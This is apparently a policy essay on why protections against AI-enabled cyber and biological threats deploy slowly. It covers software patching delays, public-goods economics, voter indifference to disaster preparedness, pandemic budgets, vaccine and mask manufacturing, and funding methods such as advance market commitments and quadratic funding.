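Installing a software fix can take a long time, even when the fix is written quickly. In December 2021 security researchers revealed a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to keep records of their activity. Its volunteer maintainers released a fix within days, then several more as people found problems with the first. But companies had built Log4j into thousands of products, and many owners of those products didn't know they were running it. The owners had to search their systems, then wait for each supplier to issue its own update.

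Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models lag six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. If that is right, a fix that takes three to five months can arrive before most attackers have an equally capable model, provided defenders find the flaw in the first month or two. A browser maker with early access could realistically do this, but a small open-source project whose maintainers already have a hundred unread reports is much less likely to.

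### Old equipment

Much of the computerised machinery in American industry is old, insecure and badly maintained, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators often run customised equipment, and manufacturers may not supply patches for it. When they do, operators struggle to test them. A faulty update could also do more harm than it would on an office computer, for example by poisoning people if the machine controls chlorine in drinking water.

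Downtime adds to the delay, because an operator may have to stop a turbine or a production line to update its controller, and stopping costs money. If a plant installs fixes only during a yearly maintenance shutdown, a fix that arrives at a random time will wait six months on average, even if its developers wrote it in 45 minutes.

Certification further slows security fixes in hospitals and other regulated places. The maker of an infusion pump needs evidence that a changed program still delivers the right dose. It may have to repeat tests on each model and explain the results to a regulator or customer. Removing these checks would get fixes out faster but would also let through more mistakes that harm patients directly.

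AI could shorten the testing. Finalists in DARPA's contest had to build systems that check their own patches, and Andrew Carney, who ran the contest, says infrastructure operators are particularly interested in this feature. Trail of Bits, which came second, has worked with the US health department to fix many flaws in medical devices. It had to build an entirely new system because device software usually comes only as machine code, which is harder for AI to read.

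But operators have been slow to accept help. Theori, which finished third, had signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure organisations. A researcher there said some firms didn't see how the tools would work on their equipment, and others thought their own security staff were enough. Some wanted to take part but couldn't get permission. Making the AI better at finding flaws won't remove any of these obstacles.

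An owner who can't update a vulnerable machine can still put a barrier in front of it. A small separate computer can let the machine's controller send out its readings while blocking every incoming command except the few that operators need. The owner may be able to install this computer without changing the controller's own software. The barrier keeps a remote attacker from directly exploiting a flaw in the controller, but the flaw remains, and a technician with an infected laptop could still bypass the barrier.

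### Paying the maintainers

Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* notes that unpaid workers often run the projects on which the internet depends. It mentions XZ Utils, a set of compression tools in which someone hid a backdoor that could have given them control of millions of systems. The attacker had spent about two years winning the trust of an overworked volunteer. A better bug finder might have caught the malicious code, but a second, paid maintainer might have kept the attacker from gaining control of the project.

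Most of the new money pays for finding flaws. DARPA offered its finalists $1.4 million after the contest and awarded them $830,000, at $10,000 for each flaw they found in real software. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026) reports that a company fund pays for Anthropic's free scans and that a related programme is aimed at power and water operators. Google has scanned open-source code for free since 2016.

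Help with the resulting work is harder to find. Anthropic supports the Open Source Security Foundation's Alpha-Omega project, which will help maintainers sort through bug reports. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic also promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project. But the company intends its scanner for teams that can already keep up with serious reports. The projects with the fewest people may therefore get the least help, even though attackers can still scan them.

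Clearing the backlog would probably be cheap. If each of the 4,458 unpatched reports took an experienced programmer two days to check and repair, the work would take about 40 person-years and cost roughly $8 million at $200,000 a year. Finding the right people would be harder than finding the money, because a newcomer may need weeks to understand a project before changing it safely. Funders could pay existing maintainers to work full time and train successors, which would also make another attack like the XZ backdoor less likely. But free fixes are a public good, so private funders alone are unlikely to pay for enough of this work.

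### What could be ready in months

How quickly an owner can harden a system depends mainly on whether it accepts updates and whether its maker still exists. The times below are judgements based on these two factors.

| System | Within months | Over years |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers, phones and cloud services | Find and install fixes for most known serious flaws | Rewrite or verify the largest programs |
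| Business and hospital servers | Test patches faster, require a second proof of identity at login, divide networks | Replace programs that no supplier supports |
| Medical devices | Put them on separate networks and update supported models | Replace the rest |
| Industrial controllers | Put barriers in front of them and practise manual operation | Replace them during planned shutdowns |

Governments would gain most by starting with the barriers and the supported machines, since neither requires new factories or a long refit. This could make many remote attacks much harder even before any turbine controllers were replaced. Old machines behind the barriers would remain vulnerable to insiders and to anyone who broke through.

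Developers could also use formal verification within months where the code is small enough. The seL4 (2025) summit's abstracts report that the share of the kernel's Arm platforms that have a proof rose from 13% to 90% in a year, and that developers added one new platform without any work from proof engineers. The program that decides which commands may reach a water pump could be no larger than seL4, so a team could realistically verify it. They could then install it in front of thousands of controllers that nobody will rewrite.

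## Why protection is underfunded before a crisis

A barrier in front of a water company's pumps protects everyone who drinks the water, but the company alone pays for the barrier. School districts that buy air cleaners and volunteers who repair shared software are in the same position.

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should provide. It should keep adding units until the benefits that everybody gets from one more unit add up to no more than that unit costs:

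MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person (the value to them of one more unit), and MC is the marginal cost. For a private purchase such as a loaf of bread, the left side would include only the buyer's benefit.

Suppose a $1,000 air cleaner is worth $300 to a building's owner and $1,500 to everyone else, including visitors and the people they would otherwise infect. The total benefit is $1,800, so the cleaner is worth buying. But the owner would lose $700 and won't buy it. The others could offer to pay, but if the $1,500 benefit is spread equally over 500 people, each gains only $3. Nobody is likely to organise a collection for such small gains, and people who refuse to contribute get the benefit anyway.

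A second and third cleaner would each add less, because the air is already cleaner.

| Air cleaner | Worth to the owner | Worth to everyone else | Total | Worth $1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $300 | $1,500 | $1,800 | Yes |
| Second | $200 | $1,000 | $1,200 | Yes |
| Third | $100 | $500 | $600 | No |

The building should have two cleaners, but an owner acting alone buys none. A government could persuade the owner to buy both without paying the full price, by offering subsidies of slightly more than $700 for the first and $800 for the second.

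Protective technology can be worth far more to society than its makers earn from it. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) cites an estimate that adding annual capacity for 1.5 billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion to society. Manufacturers were earning far less than that from the vaccines.

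### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The air cleaner example assumes that contributions simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they can combine in other ways. If x₁ to xₙ are the amounts that n people contribute and X is the protection they all get, then

- for a total-effort good, X is the sum of the contributions;
- for a weakest-link good, X equals the smallest contribution;
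- for a best-shot good, X equals the largest.

Hirshleifer showed that people acting alone come closer to providing enough of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary public good, and fall further short on a best-shot good. If several farmers each maintain a stretch of the same flood wall, a farmer who skimps floods his own land too. But if any of 20 laboratories could design a vaccine for everyone, each has a reason to let another pay. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the predicted pattern.

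The result for weakest-link goods is less comforting when some people can't afford their share. A small hospital with no security staff may know that its old server endangers the whole regional network but still be unable to replace it.

Most defences against an AI-enabled attack combine more than one type of public good. Clean air is mainly a total-effort good, because each refitted building lowers R a little, whoever owns it. Detection is mostly a best-shot good, because a single laboratory that recognises a new pathogen can warn everyone, although more sampling sites improve the odds. One programmer can write a software fix that every owner copies, but in a poorly divided network, protection depends on the last owner to install it. Vaccine design is a best-shot good, while production is a total-effort good because each factory adds to the supply of doses.

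| Defence | Type | Who has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air | Total effort | Thousands of building owners, with subsidies or a building code that reaches them all |
| Detecting a new pathogen | Mostly best shot | A government, or several together, for a few good networks that share their results |
| Writing software fixes | Best shot | One reliable funder for each important project |
| Installing software fixes | Weakest link | Each owner, with help for those who can't afford it |
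| Vaccine design | Best shot | One or a few large funders, backing several candidates because any of them may fail |
| Vaccine manufacturing | Total effort | Many countries, or one that wants its own supply |

Best-shot goods have the worst free-rider problem in theory, but they may be the easiest to fund because one rich donor can supply the whole good. Philanthropists already fund much of the untargeted pathogen sequencing in the United States. But no single donor could refit every public building in the country, which would cost an estimated $120 to $420 billion.

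Countries can also rely on one another to prepare. Glennerster and colleagues explain that a country that builds vaccine factories in advance will compete less fiercely for supplies during a pandemic, which helps countries that built nothing. But they calculate that if the United States built capacity alone, it would still gain $61 billion, or $183 per person. Brazil would gain $15 billion. Free riding therefore can't be the whole reason rich countries prepare so little.

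### What voters reward

Governments can overcome free riding by taxing everyone, but officials still have reasons to underspend on prevention. The cost falls in this year's budget, and when prevention works, nobody sees the disaster that would have happened. Responsibility is also divided, so a school district that cleans its air pays for the filters while hospitals and employers elsewhere in the city save money.

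Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward preparation. They compared county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters over the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and earthquake planning. Their model was

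vote share = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

where vote share is the percentage won by the president's party, and the spending terms are logarithms of dollars per person plus one. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a coastal county's exposure to hurricanes. The year effect removes national swings.

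The estimated coefficients were 0.454 for relief (b) and −0.136 for preparedness (c). An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000 of relief. The preparedness estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its 95% interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from −0.34 to 0.07, and the upper end is less than a sixth of the estimate for relief.

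Voters were ignoring good value. Healy and Malhotra found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next four-year election cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore prevented

$49.4 million / $6.7 million = about $7.40

of damage in one cycle, and about $15 over the lifetime of the work. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

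The often-repeated $15 figure is uncertain. Based on the standard error alone, the return in the first cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. The figure is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next project would probably return less if governments had already done the most urgent ones.

It is also unclear why voters were indifferent to preparedness spending. They ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so slow results don't explain it. They rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not collective relief such as clearing debris. Just 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the study can't show whether voters dislike preparation or just like direct payments. Either explanation is discouraging for air cleaning and pathogen monitoring, which don't pay individuals directly.

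Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute that election results reveal what people want. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. A clear majority preferred prevention even among Trump voters and people who distrusted government. Arguments for relief changed respondents' views only slightly, and respondents favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention.

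The respondents were volunteers from online panels, and the question described prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which implies the spending works. The evidence from real ballots is stronger. Gilens and colleagues found that state and local measures to fund prevention passed as often as other ballot measures.

Voters may well like prevention but not reward it, because they rarely hear about it. A line in a federal budget has no campaign to publicise it, as a ballot measure does. Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research in which legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness. In the late 1990s the federal programme Project Impact gave 57 communities preparedness grants and involved local businesses and leaders.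 The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because they couldn't rule out other differences between the counties.

A disaster can temporarily make people willing to pay for protection. Experts had been warning about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The year after the storm, 64% of California's voters approved a measure with $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans, 30% of residents said in late 2006 that repairing levees and pumps should be one of the top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions were worded differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

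### Pandemic budgets after COVID-19

The pandemic should have created a similar opportunity for funding. In July 2021 a group of Democratic senators asked for at least $30 billion to prevent and prepare for future pandemics (NY1, 2021). In September the White House published a $65.3 billion plan and called on Congress to invest at least $15 billion immediately (ASCP, *Biden Administration Seeking $65B For Future Pandemic Preparedness*, 2021). The plan included $3.1 billion for better protective equipment and $2.1 billion for stockpiles and supply chains (DCAT Value Chain Insights, *Biden Administration Outlines $65.3-Bn Pandemic Preparedness Plan*, 2021).

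NTD's *Biden Admin Releases $65 Billion Plan to Handle Future Pandemics* describes a plan lasting seven to ten years, which would have cost $6.5 to $9.3 billion a year. Recent budgets for the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the federal agency that develops and stockpiles medical defences, contain nothing on that scale. These are the agency's main accounts, from its operating plan (ASPR, 2026).

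| Account | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced research and development (BARDA) | $1,015 million | $1,050 million |
| Project BioShield, which buys medical defences | $825 million | $850 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $980 million | $1,000 million |
| Pandemic influenza | $315 million | $308 million |
| Total | $3,135 million | $3,208 million |

The 2021 plan alone would have cost two to three times as much each year as all four accounts together. The comparison is rough, because other agencies would have spent some of the plan's money. But five years after the White House published the plan, the four accounts are growing by about 2% a year, probably more slowly than prices. The agency's budget for operations and emergency response fell by 3%, from $500 million to $485 million. Only $10 million goes to a programme for "Disease X", a pathogen that nobody has identified yet,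 although an engineered weapon would probably be such a pathogen.

Congress did protect existing funding. The spending law signed in February 2026 gave the health, labour and education departments and related agencies 29.9% more than the president had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. The health department's total rose by 0.2%. But the law doesn't guarantee that the money reaches local programmes. That same month, the administration tried to take back grants from four states.

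Yudkowsky predicted that people wouldn't invest massively in defences even after a disaster. He has been right so far about the US preparedness budget, which has stayed roughly the same since a pandemic killed more than a million Americans.

The estimated return on spending more is high. Glennerster and colleagues modelled a worldwide programme that would spend $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards on vaccine factories and supplies. The programme would let the world vaccinate 70% of its population within six months of a new pandemic, about seven months sooner than if construction began after the pandemic started.

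The benefit estimate uses epidemics since 1600 to work out how often large ones occur relative to small ones, and the past 20 years to work out how often epidemics of any size occur. This gives a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 about a 1% chance each year. The estimated average loss from pandemics, in lives, output and schooling, is $712 billion a year. All figures in this table are present values, which count future money at a discount.

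| | Build in advance | Wait for the pandemic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | $785 billion | $246 billion | $539 billion |
| Expected costs | $50 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |
| Net gain | $735 billion | $231 billion | $504 billion |

If pandemics are half as likely as the model assumes, the gain is still $293 billion. Waiting becomes the better choice only if they are about 20 times rarer than the model assumes.

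A reserve factory may fail when it is needed, even if it works in a model. During COVID-19, contamination kept an American contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, from delivering vaccine from capacity the government had reserved. The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) concluded that it isn't feasible to keep factories idle until a pandemic, and that they should make other products in the meantime. Glennerster and colleagues recommend the same, and their cost figures assume that renting out the spare capacity recovers 70% of its yearly cost.

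### Protection that pays for itself

Some owners have good reasons to buy protection without any subsidy. If 20 office employees each miss three days a year because of respiratory infections, at a cost of $250 a day, their employer loses $15,000 a year. If air cleaning prevented 8% of those infections, the central estimate in Hay and colleagues' care-home trial, it would save $1,200 a year and repay the price of a $1,000 machine in ten months.

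The employer can't count on that saving, because the trial's result was also consistent with no benefit. In this office, doubt that the machine works holds back the purchase more than free riding does. A few large, convincing trials might persuade more employers than a subsidy would, and cost less. But trial results are themselves a best-shot public good, so no single employer will pay for a trial. A landlord has less reason to buy the machine than an employer does, because the staff who stay healthy work for the tenants.

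Private incentives are stronger in computer security. A company with a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million breach saves an average of $50,000 a year by halving the risk, which is enough to pay for some expert help. It has much less reason to prevent harm to others, such as patients whose records it loses or a power company that an intruder reaches through its network.

Governments can waste money by ignoring how much of a technology's benefit goes to its buyer and how much to everyone else. If an air cleaner is worth $1,100 to its owner, a $700 subsidy pays for something the owner would have bought anyway. Public money therefore achieves the most where the private benefit is small and the shared benefit is large, as with monitoring pathogens and maintaining free software.

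Governments can also prepare too much for a danger that voters can see. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the United States may have paid excessive attention to airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Passengers notice a checkpoint every time they fly, so politicians get credit for it whether or not it is the best use of the money. A government frightened of AI could make the same mistake by buying whatever looks most protective.

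### Spending under deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the probability of an event or even on how to estimate it. Researchers have a list of 476 significant epidemics since 1600, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

Even the pandemic estimates depend heavily on how the most extreme cases are treated. Glennerster and colleagues assumed that no pandemic could kill more than about 18 in every thousand people per year, the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza. When they removed this limit, the gain from preparing rose from $504 billion to $1,255 billion, so about 60% of the larger figure comes from pandemics deadlier than the limit allows. The attack in *AI 2027* would be far beyond that limit.

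A simple calculation shows how much depends on the probability. If a programme costs C and would prevent a fraction r of a catastrophe that costs L, it is worth funding when the probability p of that catastrophe satisfies

p > C / (rL)

A $60 billion programme that would prevent 10% of a $20 trillion loss is worth funding only if the chance of that loss is more than 3%. An official who puts the risk at 1% should reject the programme, and one who puts it at 20% should fund it, but no historical record can show which of them is right.

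But doubt about the probability doesn't by itself lower the programme's value or justify treating the risk as zero. An official who thinks 1% and 20% are equally likely to be correct should use the average, 10.5%. The expected benefit is then $210 billion, three and a half times the cost.

Sceptics can reply that r is just as uncertain. If a clever attacker got around most of the defences and they prevented only 1% of the loss, the threshold would rise to 30%. Deep uncertainty can also be a reason to wait, if better evidence is coming soon and the defence is quick to install. It might be reasonable to wait a year before deciding on portable air purifiers, but if a five-year refit starts a year late, spending more may not make up the lost time.

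Officials can avoid much of this argument by starting with defences that are worth funding even without an AI crisis. In Glennerster and colleagues' model, vaccine capacity already pays for itself against natural pandemics, and if AI doubled the frequency of pandemics, the gain would rise to $749 billion. A defence against mosquito-sized killer drones has no everyday use, so its funding would depend almost entirely on whose forecast officials believed.

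## Ways to pay in advance, and how they worked for vaccines and masks

COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that governments can shorten a deployment lag by paying early. Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020). Yet the first Americans outside a trial got a COVID-19 vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

| Date | Step | Time since the genome |
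|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the genome | |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle on a vaccine design | 2 days |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives it | 9 weeks |
| 27 July | The final large trials begin | 6.5 months |
| 11 December | The US regulator authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 11 months |
| 19 April 2021 | Every American adult is eligible | 15 months |

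Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because other people had spent decades on the problem. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed in 2005 that altering one building block of messenger RNA, the genetic instructions in the vaccine, made the immune system react less strongly to it. Other researchers developed the fatty droplets that carry the RNA into cells. Work on MERS, a related coronavirus, had shown how to hold the spike protein in the shape that the best antibodies recognise. Decades of research don't always lead to a vaccine. There is still none for HIV, which scientists identified in 1983.

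### What Operation Warp Speed changed

Operation Warp Speed was the US government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that officials backed candidates that worked in different ways, in case one approach failed. They chose six candidates of three types. If each had a 40% chance of working within a year, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would work was

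1 − 0.6^6 = about 95%

Companies also overlapped some trial phases with each other and with animal studies, and manufacturers started large-scale production before they had the results. The government required suppliers to put vaccine orders first.

Producing early wastes money if the vaccine fails. Let F be the cost of a factory, q the chance that the vaccine works and B the value of having it sooner. If the vaccine works, the company needs the factory anyway, so building early is worthwhile when

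qB > (1 − q)F

If a factory costs $1 billion and has a 40% chance of success, B has to be more than $1.5 billion. In the spring of 2020 the United States was losing roughly $5 billion of output a day, so the factory would have been worth the risk if success shortened the crisis by even one day.

Testing still took nine of the 11 months, partly because the final trials had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Pfizer's main result came from 170 infections among more than 40,000 people, with 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccinated group. Those infections came quickly because the virus was spreading almost everywhere. The same trial would have taken longer in a well-contained outbreak.

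Supply was slow too. By the end of January 2021, companies had released about 64 million of the 200 million doses they owed the United States by the end of March. Poor countries waited far longer. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 and delivered less than half that. By the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

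### The 100-day goal

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The UK government has promised to lead efforts to meet this goal. For COVID-19, American authorisation of a vaccine came 335 days after the genome, and the first volunteer received an injection on day 65. Starting injections on day 65 of a 100-day schedule would leave five weeks for all the human testing. CEPI therefore tries to do much of the work beforehand, by developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping trial sites and factories ready.

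Much of that work has not been done, even for known viruses. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reports that CEPI is applying its 100-day effort to an outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Scientists discovered that virus in 2007, but it had no licensed vaccine when the World Health Organization declared an emergency in May 2026.

A 100-day vaccine would also need other defences to slow the outbreak. If infections doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in 100 days, turning one case into more than eight billion. If clean air in every public building slowed the doubling time to ten days, as in the earlier example, one case would become about a thousand.

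### How the new mask factories failed

Masks are much simpler to make than vaccines, but American manufacturers couldn't keep up with demand in 2020. Six months into the pandemic, KQED reported that even 3M and Honeywell, which already had factories and customers, weren't producing enough. Officials called for domestic production, and new companies responded quickly. One was making about a million masks a day within six months, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. Companies Shifted To Make N95 Respirators During COVID. Now, They're Struggling* (2021).

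Most of these companies then lost their customers. DemeTech, a Miami company that normally makes surgical sutures, spent tens of millions of dollars on machinery and nine months getting federal approval to sell its N95s, disposable masks that filter out at least 95% of fine particles. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Can't find an N95 mask?* reports that DemeTech was left with 30 million masks it couldn't sell, while doctors and nurses elsewhere were still reusing theirs. Federal guidance adopted during the shortage encouraged this reuse. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in May 2021 that manufacturers wanted the guidance withdrawn, and that the 27 members of their trade group had already laid off half their workers.

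Chinese masks were cheaper than American ones, and many hospitals had signed long contracts with foreign suppliers before the pandemic. The national stockpile had met its target for N95s, so the government had no immediate need to buy more. Becker's Hospital Review cites industry estimates that about 70% of the mask companies founded during the pandemic have closed. American production of N95 and surgical masks fell by more than 90% between 2021 and 2023, even though the government had given manufacturers of protective equipment $1.5 billion to build factories.

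This capacity is hard to restore. In FreightWaves' *Dozens of US mask makers say they're about to shut down*, a representative of the manufacturers said that suppliers of mask material would go back to making carpets or furniture, and that their machines couldn't simply be switched back. Some mask companies sold equipment they had bought with state grants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). DemeTech's Luis Arguello told WUSF (2021) that many of the other entrepreneurs felt abandoned and wouldn't invest their savings again. If a government needs them again, it will probably have to offer signed contracts.

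Vaccine makers had advance purchase contracts in 2020. The United States promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the regulator authorised the vaccine. Mask companies often got help to buy machines but no promise that anyone would buy the masks. Vaccine makers also faced less competition from cheap rivals because of patents and strict regulation. A mask factory that has to compete with imports may need orders every year, even when there is no pandemic.

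### Respirators for essential workers

Reusable respirators could reduce the number of disposable masks needed. The usual type, an elastomeric half-mask, is a rubber or silicone facepiece with replaceable filters. It needs no construction or electricity, and a worker can keep one in a locker. It would let people who run power stations, hospitals and food supplies keep working while others stay at home.

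The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* counts about 50 million essential workers in the United States. In 2022 the national stockpile held about 540 million N95s, enough to give each of them one a day for 11 days. Reusable respirators cost $20 to $40 each, so equipping everyone would cost

50 million × $20 to $40 = $1 billion to $2 billion

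A facepiece lasts about ten years in storage and the filters about five. The Federation estimates that an employer would spend around $3 per worker per year, and that a reusable stockpile would take up 1.5% of the space needed for an equivalent supply of N95s.

Other estimates also favour reusable respirators. *Numbers unmasked* (2008) cites US workplace safety agency estimates that protecting one health worker through an influenza pandemic would cost $240 with 480 disposable respirators, or $40 with one reusable respirator and three filters. In *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (2024), Walker, Straus and colleagues put the cost per person in a pandemic year at $62.50 to $392.50 with N95s and $30 to $180 with a reusable half-mask. They cite a recommendation for 58 million half-masks, enough to protect the essential workforce for 150 days. They want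 the government to start with 200,000 for frontline hospital staff, at about $10 million, or $50 each. At that price, 58 million would cost $2.9 billion.

The total cost could be much higher. Half-masks don't seal over beards and don't fit everyone, so under the same recommendation, 10% of the stockpile would be powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a hood or mask. At $1,000 each, six million of them would cost $6 billion, twice as much as all the half-masks.

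Workers also have to be willing to wear them. In a 2021 survey that Walker and colleagues cite, about half of health workers preferred a half-mask or powered respirator to an N95, and their most common complaint was difficulty communicating. Employers normally have to provide medical evaluations before handing out half-masks, which could delay distribution in a crisis unless regulators decide beforehand when to relax the rule. Respirators protect only people who are wearing them, so they do little against a virus that nobody has detected.

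Experts have recommended reusable respirators for more than 20 years, but the respirators in the US Strategic National Stockpile are still mostly foreign-made disposables, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable respirators are needed in the Strategic National Stockpile* (2025). Officials traditionally reserved the stockpile for products with no commercial market, such as smallpox vaccine, and bought masks with emergency funds that have run out. Most of the dozen or so American companies that started making reusable respirators during the pandemic have stopped or gone out of business for lack of demand, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

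Buying all 58 million in one year would repeat the mistake made with N95s, because the manufacturers would have nothing to sell for the next nine years. Walker and colleagues recommend spreading purchases over the product's shelf life. For a facepiece that lasts ten years, that means buying about 5.8 million a year and starting replacements in the eleventh year. However, some workers would go without one for most of a decade. If AI might create a new threat by 2028, a government would do better to buy more in the first two years and accept less steady production afterwards.

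### Choosing how to pay

The main ways to pay for protection in advance differ in who loses money if a product fails.

| Method | Who bears the loss | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Advance purchase, partly paid upfront | The buyer | Respirators, portable air cleaners, vaccines |
| Advance market commitment | The manufacturer | Far-UVC lamps |
| Standing factory capacity | Whoever pays for the capacity | Vaccines, masks |
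| Building standards and mandates | Building owners | Ventilation, room for filters |
| Prizes | Teams that don't win | Software repair, cheaper pathogen tests |
| Quadratic funding | Donors and the matching fund | Small open-source projects |
| Retroactive funding | Whoever paid for the original work | Maintenance of widely used software |

**Advance purchase** is a contract to buy a set quantity from a particular company. It is quick to arrange and lets the company borrow money to expand. But the buyer has to pick the company, and might choose a bad one or buy much more than it needs. Picking a company is less risky for respirators and portable air cleaners, because they already exist and the buyer can test a sample.

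**Advance market commitments** are open to any company that meets a specification. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund paid another $3.50 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated in 2020 that this had helped immunise more than 150 million children and save about 700,000 lives. They also found that coverage in poor countries caught up faster than it did for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

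The comparison is encouraging, but the two vaccines may differ in other ways, and some of those children would have been vaccinated without the scheme. GSK and Pfizer also had suitable vaccines on sale or nearly finished when the scheme began, so the scheme is better evidence that a commitment can get companies to build factories than that it can get them to invent something.

Far-UVC lamps are in a similar position, since they work but cost too much to install widely. Suppose that a buyer promises to purchase N lamps at price p once they pass agreed tests. A company that can make them for c each, in a factory costing F, should invest if

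qN(p − c) > F

where q is the chance that its lamps pass. If the factory costs $100 million, each lamp costs $150 to make, the promised price is $250 and q is 50%, N must be more than two million. The buyer would then owe $500 million, but only if the lamps passed. Two million lamps would cover about a fifth of American classrooms.

The buyer would have to set limits for light exposure, ozone and lamp life, and decide what counts as proof that the lamps prevent infection. No regulator settles these questions for far-UVC. Works in Progress points out that anyone can sell a lamp without approval, so no agency tells a cautious school that the lamps work. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities suggest spending about $20 million on a single clinical project, and up to $200 million on a programme of safety studies, field trials and advocacy. A funder should probably start the studies before making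 the purchase commitment, or at the same time.

Which lamps to buy also depends on how soon a crisis is expected. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities think $5 million could fund developing new solid-state light sources, but mass production might be five to ten years away. Krypton chloride lamps are available now, though even large orders might not cut their price by more than two-thirds. For anyone who expects a crisis before 2030, the existing lamps are the better choice despite their price.

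**Standing factory capacity** avoids the delay of building from scratch, but the payments for it are easy to cut when there is no emergency. Congress cancelled such payments for protective equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) describes how the organisation behind Warp Speed dissolved and the health department took over its work. Factories also need healthy workers. The Federation cites a federal plan's estimate that up to 40% of staff would be absent in an extreme pandemic, and it recommends that subsidised mask factories keep respirators for their own staff.

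**Building standards and mandates** create demand without a large government budget, and owners have to keep meeting them. But codes for new construction work slowly. If builders replace or thoroughly renovate 2% of buildings a year, a new code covers only 10% after five years. A mandate for existing buildings works faster but puts the cost on owners, some of whom can't afford it. The Federation suggests a compromise in which organisations that accept federal emergency funding would have to be able to increase their ventilation or filtration when needed.

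**Prizes** work when a sponsor can describe success but doesn't know who will achieve it, as in DARPA's contest for software repair. The contest produced capable tools, but the third-placed team still struggled to get infrastructure companies to use them. Because a prize for a prototype doesn't get it installed, a sponsor could hold back part of the money until the winner's tool is protecting real systems.

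Buterin has promoted two further methods, which people have mostly used for open-source software. In **quadratic funding**, which he developed with Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, individuals donate to projects and a central fund adds more. If the donations are c₁ to cₙ, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The formula rewards broad support. A project with 100 donors who give $1 each receives $10,000, while a project with one donor who gives $100 receives only $100. To see why, let cᵢ be donor i's gift and S the sum of the square roots of all the gifts. If donor i gives one more dollar, the project receives about S/√cᵢ more dollars. The donor therefore keeps giving until an extra dollar for the project is worth √cᵢ/S to them. Across all donors, these values sum to S/S = 1, so the last dollar spent is worth one dollar to all of them combined. This is Samuelson's condition for the right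 amount of a public good.

The obvious problem is cheating, since one person could split $100 among 100 fake accounts and also obtain $10,000. The fund must also be large enough to pay the amounts the formula produces. Finally, donors need to have heard of the project, and people who give generously to a popular app may not know about the compression library it uses.

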